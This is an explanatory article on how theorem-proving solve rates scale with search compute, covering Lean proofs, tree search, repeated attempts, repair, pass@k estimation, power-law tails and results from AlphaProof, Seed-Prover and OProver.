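# How theorem-proving performance scales with search compute, and what that implies for forecasts of AI mathematics

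## What does it mean to give a theorem prover more search?

Automated theorem proving is the field of computer science that develops programs to find mathematical proofs. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) counts Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, as the first AI program. In current systems a neural network proposes the proof steps, and since 2024 such systems have solved problems from the hardest mathematics competitions for school and university students.

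Giving a theorem prover more search means increasing its search budget, such as by letting it work on a problem for several days instead of two minutes. Its solve rate, the share of a problem set it can prove within the budget, rises as the budget grows. If the rise is regular, one can extend the curve to estimate what the prover would solve with a larger budget. How far to trust that forecast depends first on what counts as a proof and what counts as budget.

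### A proof that a program can check

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, and checking one takes an expert's time. A formal proof is written in a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Most of the systems discussed here use Lean, a "proof assistant".

Take the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, which Yang and colleagues use to introduce Lean. It looks too obvious to need proof. But Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. That gives n + 0 = n at once. It does not give 0 + n = n, which needs induction:

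```
theorem demo (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line states the theorem. The remaining lines are tactics, small programs that turn the current goal into simpler ones. The induction tactic produces two goals. The first, 0 + 0 = 0, holds by definition, which is what `rfl` invokes. The second is the step from n to n + 1, where we may assume 0 + n = n, named `ih`. Regrouping 0 + (n + 1) as (0 + n) + 1 and substituting the assumption leaves n + 1 = n + 1, and no goals remain. Lean uses the tactics to build a "proof term", a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and a trusted component called the kernel verifies it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes this machinery as the environment for AlphaProof,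 Google DeepMind's prover.

Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, held 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems by Yang and colleagues' 2024 count, and a prover may use any of them. Gaps in the library also limit what a prover can attempt. When DeepMind built AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked so much Olympiad-style geometry that many such problems could not be stated, so the team gave them to a separate program.

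A proof assistant checks a proof but doesn't find one. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organization that develops Lean, compares it to a "verify" button in an Asterisk essay. No algorithm can settle every statement in a language as expressive as a proof assistant's, so provers guess and test. Automatic checking makes this practical. If a system fails 8,191 times and then succeeds, it has proved the theorem, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. If the proofs were in ordinary language, a person or another model would have to read them, and language models are good at producing wrong proofs that look right.

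The checker also accepts disproofs, which are proofs of the negation. DeepMind's team used disproofs to rule out wrong answers at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several problems asked contestants to find an answer and prove it correct. A language model generated 500 candidate answers per problem. AlphaProof searched for at most ten minutes on each candidate and refuted 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1, 98% for Problem 2 and only 7% for Problem 6.

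Lean checks only what is written in the file. A file can compile with an unfinished step marked `sorry` or with an extra axiom, so careful evaluations run a second program that rejects both. A subtler fault is misformalization, where the formal statement differs in meaning from the original problem. If the toy theorem includes the hypothesis n < 0, which no natural number satisfies, Lean will accept a proof that 0 + n = n + 5. Hubert and colleagues found statements with contradictory hypotheses in a standard benchmark and corrected them before testing.

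Scores for formal and informal proofs should not be plotted on the same axis. People grade informal proofs and can give partial credit, while Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. The same model can also be much better at one than the other. *LEAP* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 Olympiad-level problems that Lean experts had formalized by hand. The model did substantially worse at formal proof than at proof in natural language. With 128 attempts per problem, it formally proved 20.0% of the basic set and 3.3% of the advanced set. Search budgets also leave out the work of writing the formal statements. At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand and were unable to translate one combinatorics problem during the whole first day.

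### Contests and benchmarks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has been held for pre-university students since 1959. Each year has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). The Putnam competition is the North American contest for undergraduates and has twelve problems a year.

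miniF2F and PutnamBench are collections of old contest problems translated into Lean. miniF2F, the older of the two, covers high-school competitions. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) left it out of *h1*, a study from Meta, because modern models have essentially solved it. PutnamBench holds 672 problems from past Putnam competitions. Hubert and colleagues kept 189 of these, all from even-numbered years since 1990, as a test set for AlphaProof. They also had experts formalize 258 past IMO problems (everything but geometry) for a second test set, formal-imo.

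### Four ways to spend search

**Tree search** builds a proof one tactic at a time. The root of the tree is the statement, here 0 + n = n. A neural network takes the goal as input and proposes tactics. It might propose `rfl`, which Lean rejects, and induction, which splits the goal in two. Each new proof state becomes a node, and the program expands nodes until it has closed every goal the proof needs.

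In AlphaProof the network has 3 billion parameters and gives two outputs for each state, a list of tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. One "simulation" walks from the root to an unexpanded state, samples tactics there, runs them in Lean, and passes the estimate for that state back up the path. At each fork it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

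Q(a) is large when few steps seem to remain. π(a) is the network's initial preference for the tactic, adjusted for how strongly to favour the highest-ranked tactics. N counts earlier visits to all the tactics at the fork, N(a) counts visits to this one, and c sets the weight on exploration. As the search revisits a favoured tactic, that tactic's second term shrinks and the search moves to less-visited alternatives. After an induction, both goals need proofs, so the program reverses its usual preference for fewer remaining steps and works on the goal that looks harder. A larger budget allows more simulations and also widens the tree, because AlphaProof samples extra tactics at states it visits often.

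In **repeated whole-proof attempts**, a language model writes out an entire proof without a search tree, and Lean accepts or rejects it. For the toy theorem, one sample might cite a lemma that does not exist, another might try `rfl` alone, and a third might contain the four lines above. The samples are independent, so they can all run at the same time, but a failed one does not help the next. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

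**Repair** uses the failed attempts, since Lean returns an error message or a list of unproved goals with each one. The instructions that Moalla and colleagues give their model include a worked example on the mirror-image theorem, n + 0 = n. The first attempt uses a general simplification tactic, which leaves a goal unproved. The second sets up an induction with a placeholder in each case, to see what each case requires. The third fills in the cases but cites a lemma under a name that Lean does not recognize. The fourth replaces the induction with an arithmetic tactic, `omega`, which finishes the proof. The example is contrived, since Lean can get n + 0 = n directly from the definition of addition, but on real problems the model repeats the same kind of cycle, sometimes for days.

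Repairing failed proofs can replace many fresh attempts. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that its system needed 8,192 attempts to prove Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO without repair. The lightest repair setting solved it with 8 to 16 attempts, each refined up to 8 to 16 times, which the developers equate with 64 to 256 whole proofs. This is a single problem, and a refinement that takes in the old proof and its errors uses a different amount of compute from a fresh attempt. The system's heaviest setting generates some 5,000 conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or disprove each, and over several days collects thousands of proved facts from which to build the final proof.

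Unlike all of these, **test-time reinforcement learning** changes the network itself. For a hard target, AlphaProof uses a language model to generate hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, and analogies. For the toy theorem, these might include 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + (0 + n) = n, and the more general m + n = n + m. The prover attempts the variants alongside the target, trains only on the proofs and disproofs it finds, and tries again with the updated network until it proves the target. This took two to three days for each of the three problems AlphaProof solved at the 2024 IMO.

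### What a budget counts

Developers train a system once, before it meets the test problems, and that training helps with everything it later attempts, whereas search has to be run again for each new problem. At small search budgets, training uses far more compute than search. AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips working for a day), and producing its practice problems took roughly 100,000 more. The smallest search budget that Hubert and colleagues report is 2 TPU-minutes per problem, or about six TPU-hours for all 189 held-out Putnam problems.

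The largest compute budget is 500 TPU-days per problem, spent on test-time reinforcement learning. Over the benchmark's 189 problems, that comes to 94,500 TPU-days, more than the main training run used. This method trains the model, but its compute is counted as search. The 500 TPU-days is an average over the whole benchmark, so it does not show how much compute any particular proof took.

Other groups measure search in other units, most commonly the attempt, which is the least informative. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by the prover Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one attempt by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work with feedback. Both appear in the literature as pass@1. In their own system, h1, a single successful attempt took up to 1,123 rounds. Simulations are better defined, but they apply only to provers that search a tree, and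 the compute each one takes depends on the size of the network and how long Lean takes to run the tactics.

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model takes in and puts out. Counting them is an unreliable way to compare the cost of two runs, because a model can reuse stored work on text it has already processed. On the price list that Moalla and colleagues use for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a million tokens of such cached input cost $0.0028 and a million tokens of output cost $0.28, so two runs with equal token counts can differ by as much as a hundredfold in price.

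Hours depend on how many machines run at once, so 50 TPU-days of compute can take one day on fifty chips or fifty days on one. Two systems can also rank in opposite orders by hours and by dollars. Both h1 (with GPT-5.2) and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam. The h1 runs cost $565 in total, while Numina had a budget cap of $1,800. But h1 took 9,636 minutes, summed over the problems, and Numina took 3,889. The dollar comparison is loose because the h1 figure is a measured cost and the Numina figure is a spending limit.

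Dollars come closest to a usable common unit, provided one knows which costs are counted and how. Suppose a prover has a cap of $10 per problem, solves one problem for $2 and spends the full $10 failing on another. Its cost is $6 per problem attempted, $12 per problem solved, or $2 if one counts only the successful run. Published figures use all three conventions, and they also omit some costs. The costs in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) include paid model calls on failed problems but not the hardware that runs Lean, where a single check may take up to ten minutes by default. List prices also change for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

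Moalla and colleagues would prefer to compare the number of arithmetic operations, but companies that sell closed models rarely disclose enough to count them. The team instead compares cost in dollars at a fixed price list, and holds the model constant when comparing harnesses, the tools and control loops built around a model. It is safest to look for a trend in a curve for one system in one unit, because that requires no conversion.

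## What shape should the curve of solve rate against search take?

Repeated whole-proof attempts are the easiest kind of search to analyse because each attempt starts from scratch and Lean checks whether it worked. The shape of the curve therefore follows from elementary probability, without any experiments.

### One problem

Suppose a prover has probability p of proving a certain theorem in a single attempt. It fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

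1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, the chance of finding a proof is 1% after one attempt, 10% after ten, 63% after a hundred and 99% after five hundred. For small p, the prover needs about 1/p attempts for a 63% chance and about 2.3/p for a 90% chance.

Plotted against the logarithm of k, this chance follows an S-curve. For any small p, it climbs from 10% to 90% as k grows about 22-fold. A theorem with p = 0.0001 has the same curve, shifted to values of k 100 times larger. A line that stays straight over several tenfold increases in budget therefore has to come from a mixture of problems rather than a single one.

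The formula also assumes that something can recognize a single correct attempt among the failures. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers from a small Llama 3 model for each of 128 word problems in MATH, a benchmark that asks for a final answer and no proof. At least one of the first 100 answers was correct on 82.9% of the problems, and at least one of the 10,000 on 98.44%. But when the team used voting or a scoring model to pick a single answer, the largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 answers was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A prover can use Lean to check every attempt, so it solves a problem whenever at least one attempt is correct.

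### Estimating the chance from a sample

The value of p is unknown, so one has to run the prover n times and count the successes, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a result that is too low on average.

For a theorem with p = 0.1 and ten recorded attempts, the true pass@10 is 65%. About a third of the time, all ten attempts fail and the shortcut returns zero. When two or three attempts succeed, it returns at most 97%, which is too little to offset those zeros. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, the shortcut gives 49%.

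The standard remedy comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets of the recorded attempts that contain only failures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise describes the estimate as the chance that a random subset of k attempts contains a success. With ten attempts and one success, half of all subsets of five include the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, while the shortcut gives 41%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated experiments equals the true value.

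The pass@k estimator needs at least k attempts on every problem, so it cannot extend a curve beyond the data. It is also noisy when k is close to the number of attempts, n. When k equals n, the estimate for a single problem is either 0 or 1. For a problem that each attempt has a 10% chance of solving, with n = 10, the formulas in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) give a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for pass@1 and 48 for pass@10. Averaging over many problems reduces both figures. The paper also shows that estimates at different k are not independent, because they reuse the same attempts. A published pass@k curve can therefore look smooth even when it is based on little data.

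Another shortcut is to average p over the whole problem set and put that average into the formula. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that this overstates pass@k when difficulty varies. For example, if a set contains one theorem with p = 0.2 and one that the prover can never prove, the average p is 0.1, which gives a pass@10 of 65%. But the first theorem has an 89% chance of being proved in ten attempts and the second has none, so the expected solve rate is 45%. Pass@k should therefore be calculated for each problem first and then averaged.

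### Where a straight line comes from

If the success chances (p) of a benchmark's problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in a million and 1, a sixth of the problems have p between one in a million and one in 100,000, another sixth between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and so on up to 1.

With k attempts per problem, the prover solves nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that boundary by a factor of ten, which adds about a sixth of the problems and raises the solve rate by about 17 percentage points. In the middle of the range, the exact average solve rate is close to (ln k + 0.58)/13.8, where 13.8 is ln 1,000,000.

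| Attempts per problem | Expected solve rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 100 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 54.2% |
| 10,000 | 70.8% |
| 100,000 | 86.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 100.0% |

The curve is effectively log-linear from ten to 100,000 attempts, then flattens because few unsolved problems remain. Going from 100,000 to a million attempts adds under 12 percentage points, and going from a million to ten million adds under 2.

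An even spread of difficulty across the problem set is enough to produce a log-linear curve, such as the one ByteDance reports for Seed-Prover 1.5, so the curve need not reflect any special property of the search method. Each tenfold increase in attempts raises the solve rate by roughly the share of problems whose p lies in the corresponding tenfold band. If p on the same benchmark ranged only from one in a thousand to one, each tenfold increase would add 33 percentage points, and the gains would end after a few thousand attempts. The line would be steeper because the problems were closer together in difficulty for this prover, not because the prover was better at searching.

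In the same picture, the slope of a curve is the gain from more search with one system, while a shift is the movement of the whole curve when the system improves. If a better model multiplied every small p by ten, the curve would move one tenfold step to the left and keep its shape. Brown and colleagues found something close to this when they compared models of different sizes from the same family on the same task. The S-curves had similar slopes but different horizontal positions, so each model needed about the same multiple of attempts to go from one given solve rate to a higher one.

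A prover's curve on competition problems depends on how many of them have a per-attempt success probability p near 1/k, where k is the number of attempts, for the budgets tested. An open research problem may have a p far below that of any problem in the set, and the curve gives no information about problems outside the set's range of p.

### Diminishing returns in older provers

Classical theorem provers search by fixed logical rules, without a language model. Such a program usually does the same thing each time it runs, so the idea of a success probability per attempt doesn't apply. Problems differ instead in how long the program takes to solve them. The search curve is the share of problems solved within a given time limit, and it is log-linear if the logarithms of the solving times are evenly spread.

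Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner, who created the TPTP library of test problems for theorem provers, described a "Peter Principle Point", named after the maxim that employees rise until they reach a job they cannot do. According to TPTP's *Resource Limit Independence*, every system has such a point, beyond which a linear increase in resources has little effect. Many provers are complete, meaning that with unlimited time and memory they would find a proof of any provable statement. But the number of possibilities grows so quickly with search depth that completeness is little help in practice.

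This apparent ceiling is consistent with the log-linear curves, which also flatten when plotted on a linear scale. On the imaginary benchmark above, going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts adds 5 points, while going from 100,000 to 101,000 adds less than a tenth of a point. Similarly, an extra minute may help after one minute of search, but it won't after a day. So we can't tell from this observation whether a hundredfold increase would still raise the solve rate.

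Sutcliffe and Suttner concluded that testers should give each system enough resources to reach its Peter Principle Point, and then check which problems it can solve. *Evaluating General Purpose ATP Systems* similarly defines progress as solving harder problems within the same resource limits, which corresponds to a shift in the search curve. Real improvements are often less uniform, because tuning a prover to solve some problems can make it fail on others it used to solve, as TPTP's *Aims and Motivations* notes.

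### Long tails and plateaus

The even spread was convenient but arbitrary. In general, the curve's shape at large budgets depends on the tail of the difficulty distribution, meaning the number of problems with very small p.

Let f(p) be the density of problems at success chance p. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all p. For large k the factor (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is around 1/k or smaller. If the density near zero follows a power law, f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1), the integral comes to

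unsolved share ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a constant once b is fixed. The failures on each problem vanish exponentially, yet the failures on the whole set shrink only as a power of k, because there are always some harder problems left. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1). With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the failures. An unsolved share of 40% drops to 20%, then 10%, then 5%, so each step brings half the gain of the one before.

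In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved this result and, under mild conditions, its converse, that a power law in the failures requires a power-law tail of hard problems. They wanted to explain why the logarithm of the average solve rate in Brown and colleagues' data followed a power law although the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially.

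An exception in the team's analysis of attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules supports this explanation. For one Llama 3 model, success rose faster than any power law. Every prompt in that test set had worked at least once within the budget, so no tail of very hard prompts slowed the curve.

A power law and a straight line can be hard to tell apart over a limited range. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted −log(solve rate) = a · k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts, to the results of Pythia, a family of small open models, on the 128 MATH problems. The exponent b rose from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. For the largest, the fitted curve gives solve rates of 2%, 17%, 47%, 73% and 87% at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The three middle points lie nearly on a straight line when plotted against log k, but extending that line gives a solve rate slightly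 above 100% at 10,000 attempts.

The evidence for a power law is weaker for formal proof. Brown and colleagues ran two Llama 3 models on 130 Lean problems from miniF2F, with 10,000 attempts at each. Solve rates rose smoothly, as they did on the other tasks, but a power law fit the curves noticeably worse.

If a share z of the problems has p = 0, the solve rate levels off at 1 − z as the prover makes more attempts. A language model that gives every possible text some probability would in principle write any proof eventually, so exact zeros usually have other causes. The problem may have been misformalized as a false statement, or every proof may be longer than the output limit. Brown and colleagues found a case of this kind among 128 school-level word problems. Within 10,000 attempts, their larger Llama model found the listed answer to every problem except one, for which the listed answer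 was wrong.

Very small values of p look like zeros in a finite experiment. All the Pythia models failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, despite 10,000 attempts at each. Those failures rule out a p much above 3 in 10,000 for any given problem, but p could still be 1 in 100,000, because a problem that hard has a 90% chance of going unsolved in 10,000 attempts.

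If the hardest sixth of the imaginary benchmark were replaced with statements that the prover can never prove, the solve rate at 10,000 attempts would barely change, from 70.8% to 70.1%. At a million attempts, it would be 83.3% instead of 98.4%. The two benchmarks would be hard to tell apart using data up to 10,000 attempts, so anyone extrapolating from that data could miss that one curve is about to flatten.

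### Predicting large budgets from small ones

The usual way to forecast pass@k from a handful of attempts per problem is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the solve rate against the logarithm of k. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicted solve rates above 100%. Ordinary regression wrongly treats the pass@k estimates as independent and equally precise. With too few attempts, the fit may also capture only a temporary trend that ends once the hardest problems begin to dominate.

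They instead start from the distribution of difficulty, assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on 0 to 1. They choose the parameters that best explain the observed counts of successes and failures, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to estimate the solve rate at any k. They also send more of the sampling budget to the problems with the fewest successes, because the solve rate at large k depends heavily on whether a hard problem has p = 0.001 or 0.0001 but hardly at all on whether an easier one has p = 0.25 or 0.75.

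To test the method, they took existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, used a small part of each to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000, and compared the predictions with the full record. The beta-based predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets. An earlier method by Schaeffer and several of the same colleagues also modelled the spread of difficulty, but its predictions were consistently too low at large k.

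This is good evidence that the spread of p is the right thing to model, but it is weaker evidence about theorem provers, because the test sets contained word problems, programming tasks and harmful requests but no formal proofs. Also, 10,000 attempts are too few to measure success chances below one in 10,000. A beta distribution puts no problems at exactly p = 0, so its forecast always climbs towards 100% eventually and cannot predict a plateau.

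### When attempts build on earlier work

All of the above assumes that each attempt starts from nothing with the same p. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier failures, but many of the strongest provers repair their drafts, store lemmas, extend a search tree or retrain the network. One can still measure a curve for such a system, but one can no longer calculate the result of a long attempt from the success rate of short ones.

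A long attempt can be worth more than its length suggests if the prover finds the right idea early and needs the remaining time to carry it out. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, model these two stages separately. They divide the budget into equal blocks. In each block the prover has a chance α of finding a workable strategy, if it has none yet. Let ε(j) be the chance that it completes the proof within j blocks of finding the strategy, counting the block in which it found it. The chance of a proof within K blocks is then

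s(K) = α · ε(K) + α(1 − α) · ε(K − 1) + … + α(1 − α)^(K−1) · ε(1)

Each term is the probability that the prover finds the strategy in a particular block, multiplied by the probability that it finishes in the time that remains. If the prover always finishes in the block where it finds the strategy, every ε is 1 and the sum reduces to 1 − (1 − α)^K, the formula for independent attempts.

Suppose instead that α is 0.1 and that the chance of completion is 20% within one block, 60% within two and 100% within three. A fresh one-block attempt then succeeds 2% of the time. The geometric formula predicts a 5.9% chance of success for three blocks, which is correct for three separate attempts, but a single three-block attempt succeeds 17% of the time.

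Hasan and colleagues tested the model on 57 olympiad problems, 35 of them from 2026 competitions, with four language models. The language models wrote proofs in ordinary language, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded them. A panel of olympiad medalists agreed with its verdict on 48 of 50 sampled proofs. To measure short-run success, the team ran 24 fresh attempts at each problem, each one block (200,000 output tokens) long. To measure completion separately, they ran three eight-block attempts in which the language model was given a correct strategy of at most 25 words at the start. They then predicted the results of longer unaided attempts that they had not used to fit the model.

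The second stage mattered more for Claude Opus 4.8 than for GPT-5.5. Given the strategy, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts in the first block and 168 within eight, so extra time for completion could add little. The simple geometric formula predicted its unaided eight-block curve with a typical error of 2.4 solved attempts out of 171. Opus, given the strategy, completed 113 in the first block and 153 within eight. The geometric formula had a typical error of 7.2 for Opus. The two-stage model cut that to 3.7, or to 2.9 when it also pooled information across problems to steady the estimates. Pooling without the second stage did not help.

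The content of the strategy mattered too. Each model did no better with the strategy for a different problem than with no strategy.

The model failed for Muse Spark 1.2, predicting 78.5 successes for sets of four two-block attempts when Muse achieved 93. Most of the error came from the first block, where Muse succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with only 27.0% in the short runs used for fitting. The instructions told Muse its total budget, which may have changed how it worked, though the team did not test this. Muse's results also contradicted the assumption that completion does not depend on when the strategy arrives. Of 71 attempts, Muse solved 34 when given the strategy at the start and 17 when given it after three unsuccessful blocks, so accumulated work can evidently hinder a prover as well as help it. Timing made almost no difference for the other provers.

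These numbers do not carry over directly to Lean. In 38 of its 171 unaided long attempts, Muse stopped because it could find no gap in its own proof, although none of its proofs had passed the grader. A prover connected to Lean would have received an error and could have continued. But writing a formal proof takes much longer than sketching its idea, so the completion stage may well matter more for formal systems, which Hasan and colleagues did not test.

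Measuring completion in this way also requires a correct strategy for each problem, which nobody has for an open problem. The team tried to avoid this requirement by learning typical completion behaviour from 38 of the problems and predicting the other 19 without their strategies. For Opus, the typical error was 5.0 out of 114 attempts, compared with 6.2 for a pooled geometric forecast and 3.4 for the model when it had the strategies. For GPT-5.5, the geometric forecast was still more accurate.

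## How much does more search raise solve rates on competition problems?

On past competition problems, a tenfold increase in search has raised the solve rate by anywhere from less than one percentage point to about seven, averaged over each prover's range of budgets. Some tenfold steps have added more, in one case almost 13 points. These figures come from budget sweeps, in which researchers run a prover on a fixed set of problems at several budgets. The gain depends on the subject, the prover and how much that prover can already solve. In the largest sweep, the search method also changes partway through.

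### A 360,000-fold range of compute

Hubert and colleagues ran AlphaProof on past IMO and Putnam problems with budgets from 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days per problem. The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest, or about 5.6 tenfold increases. The last column below gives each subject's average gain per tenfold increase.

| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days | Points per tenfold |
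|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 5.0 |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% | 6.7 |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% | 6.2 |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% | 4.4 |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 7.1 |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% | 4.0 |
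| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 5.5 |

Number theory gained the most in both competitions. IMO combinatorics gained only nine points over the whole range, and four out of five problems were still unsolved at the end.

These rows are not search curves for a single system. In the first two budget columns, AlphaProof searches a tree with a fixed network, and a larger budget allows more simulations. Most of these explore further along tactics already in the tree. AlphaProof samples six tactics when it first expands a state, and another six only after many more visits. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source prover that copies this design, gives the rule as M ≤ C · N^α, where N is the number of visits to the state and M is the number of batches so far. With AlphaProof's settings (C = 0.01, α = 0.6), the second batch comes after about 2,150 visits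 and the third after about 6,800. A small search may therefore never try a step that the network rarely proposes.

The last two columns use test-time reinforcement learning, which retrains the network on variants of the target problem. The extra compute in these columns goes to training on these variants as well as to larger search trees. AlphaProof starts with 125 simulations per attempt and doubles the number after each failure, so seven failures in a row bring it to 16,000. In the main training run, it raised the number by only 17% after each failure.

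Both the budget and the method change between the two results, from tree search at 12 TPU-hours to test-time reinforcement learning at 50 TPU-days. Neither method has an entry at the other's budget, so we can't tell how much of the rise is due to each change.

Extrapolating from the tree-search columns alone gives forecasts that are far off for several subjects. Extending the line by three more tenfold increases in compute, to 500 TPU-days, gives a solve rate of 17% for Putnam linear algebra, where AlphaProof reached 38.9%, and 46% for Putnam analysis, where it reached 64.3%. For IMO number theory the forecast is too high, at 88% compared with an actual 75.7%.

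The step from 50 to 500 TPU-days is a cleaner measurement because the method stays the same. It added 4.7 points in IMO algebra, 5.4 in number theory and 2.7 in combinatorics, and between 5.0 and 12.8 points on the Putnam subjects. We can't tell from a single tenfold step whether the curve is straight.

Putnam geometry is the only subject in which the solve rate falls, from 39.5% to 30.0%. The supplement to the AlphaProof paper does not explain the drop or give the number of problems in each subject, but one can guess from the percentages that geometry has 20, the smallest number that allows both 30.0% (six solved) and 35.0% (seven solved). Since 39.5% of 20 is 7.9 problems, that figure would have to be an average over several runs. If so, the drop is about two problems and could easily be due to chance, because a new run may not find every proof that an earlier one found.

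The 39.5% for geometry could also be a copying error, because number theory has the same figure in the same row. Without that entry, geometry rises from 4.3% to 30.0% and then 35.0%, like the other subjects. This one number is not enough to conclude that more search made AlphaProof worse at geometry.

Some of the gains in the table look just as fragile when converted to numbers of problems solved. The last two figures for IMO combinatorics match 13 and 15 solved out of 74, and those for Putnam linear algebra match 5 and 7 out of 18. If those counts are right, the final tenfold increase in compute produced two more proofs in each subject. In combinatorics, that increase would have used about 33,000 additional TPU-days at the average budget.

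### Proofs that take days to find

Large search budgets also helped ByteDance's second prover, which combines three language models. Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) tested it on 660 PutnamBench problems in *Seed-Prover 1.5*. The first model writes a proof in ordinary language, and the second turns it into a Lean outline whose lemmas still need proofs. The third tries to prove or disprove each lemma, using Lean, a Mathlib search tool and Python. It makes up to nine runs per lemma, with at most 28 tool calls in each.

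If all the runs fail, the system writes a new informal proof and outline for that lemma, which produces smaller lemmas. If it disproves a lemma, it revises the outline. The process can go four levels deep. If the problem is still unsolved, the system searches again from the beginning, with all the lemmas proved so far available, and can go another four levels.

The number of solved problems rose roughly log-linearly with compute. The system solved most of them within the first few hours but was still finding new proofs in the 53rd hour. With up to 10 H20-days of compute per problem (the H20 is an Nvidia chip), it solved 580 of the 660 problems, or 87.9%.

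This is evidence that long searches can be worthwhile, since a test that stopped after a few hours would have missed the late proofs. But the line can't continue for long, because only 12 percentage points remain. The line also describes a whole procedure rather than repeated attempts by one model. The team increased both the number of parallel attempts and the depth of the search, and the second search builds on the first. The third model alone, with up to 64 runs per problem, solved 359 problems. The full procedure solved 221 more, but it also used more compute, so these two results don't show how much of the gain came from the outlines and how much from the extra search.

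The team gives exact times for the 2025 Putnam, whose problems were new. The system had solved 3 of the 12 problems after one hour, 5 after two hours, 9 after four and 11 after nine. It never solved the twelfth. The team allowed up to 40 H20-days per problem and ran more attempts in parallel to save time, so these hours are not comparable with those on PutnamBench. The pattern is still similar, and each doubling of the time up to four hours added two to four problems.

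The problems that need the most search are not always the ones that people find hardest. The original *Seed-Prover* lists problems solved at its light, medium and heavy settings, with ratings on a common scale of olympiad difficulty. Problem 1 of the 2024 IMO, rated only 5, is listed under the medium setting, while Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, rated 15, needed only the light one. Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO is also rated 15 and needed the heavy setting. A few examples can't establish a correlation either way, but they are a reason not to estimate a prover's chance of success from a human difficulty rating.

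### Curves that flatten

Tenfold increases in search don't always produce equal gains in solve rate. Ma, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OProver*, tested an open prover with 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The prover writes a complete proof, then tries again using Lean's errors and proofs of similar theorems. The budget B is the total number of drafts. A budget of 256 drafts allows 256 independent attempts, 32 chains of eight successive drafts, or some other combination. The team's measure, BestPass(B), is the solve rate of the best combination at each budget.

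| Benchmark | B = 8 | B = 256 | Points per tenfold | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 87.5% | 92.8% | 3.5 | 42% |
| ProverBench | 51.3% | 56.9% | 3.7 | 11% |
| ProofNet | 25.6% | 32.8% | 4.8 | 10% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 15.5% | 22.0% | 4.3 | 8% |
| PutnamBench | 6.4% | 11.3% | 3.3 | 5% |

MathOlympiadBench contains competition problems, ProofNet contains theorems from undergraduate textbooks, and ProverBench contains some of both.

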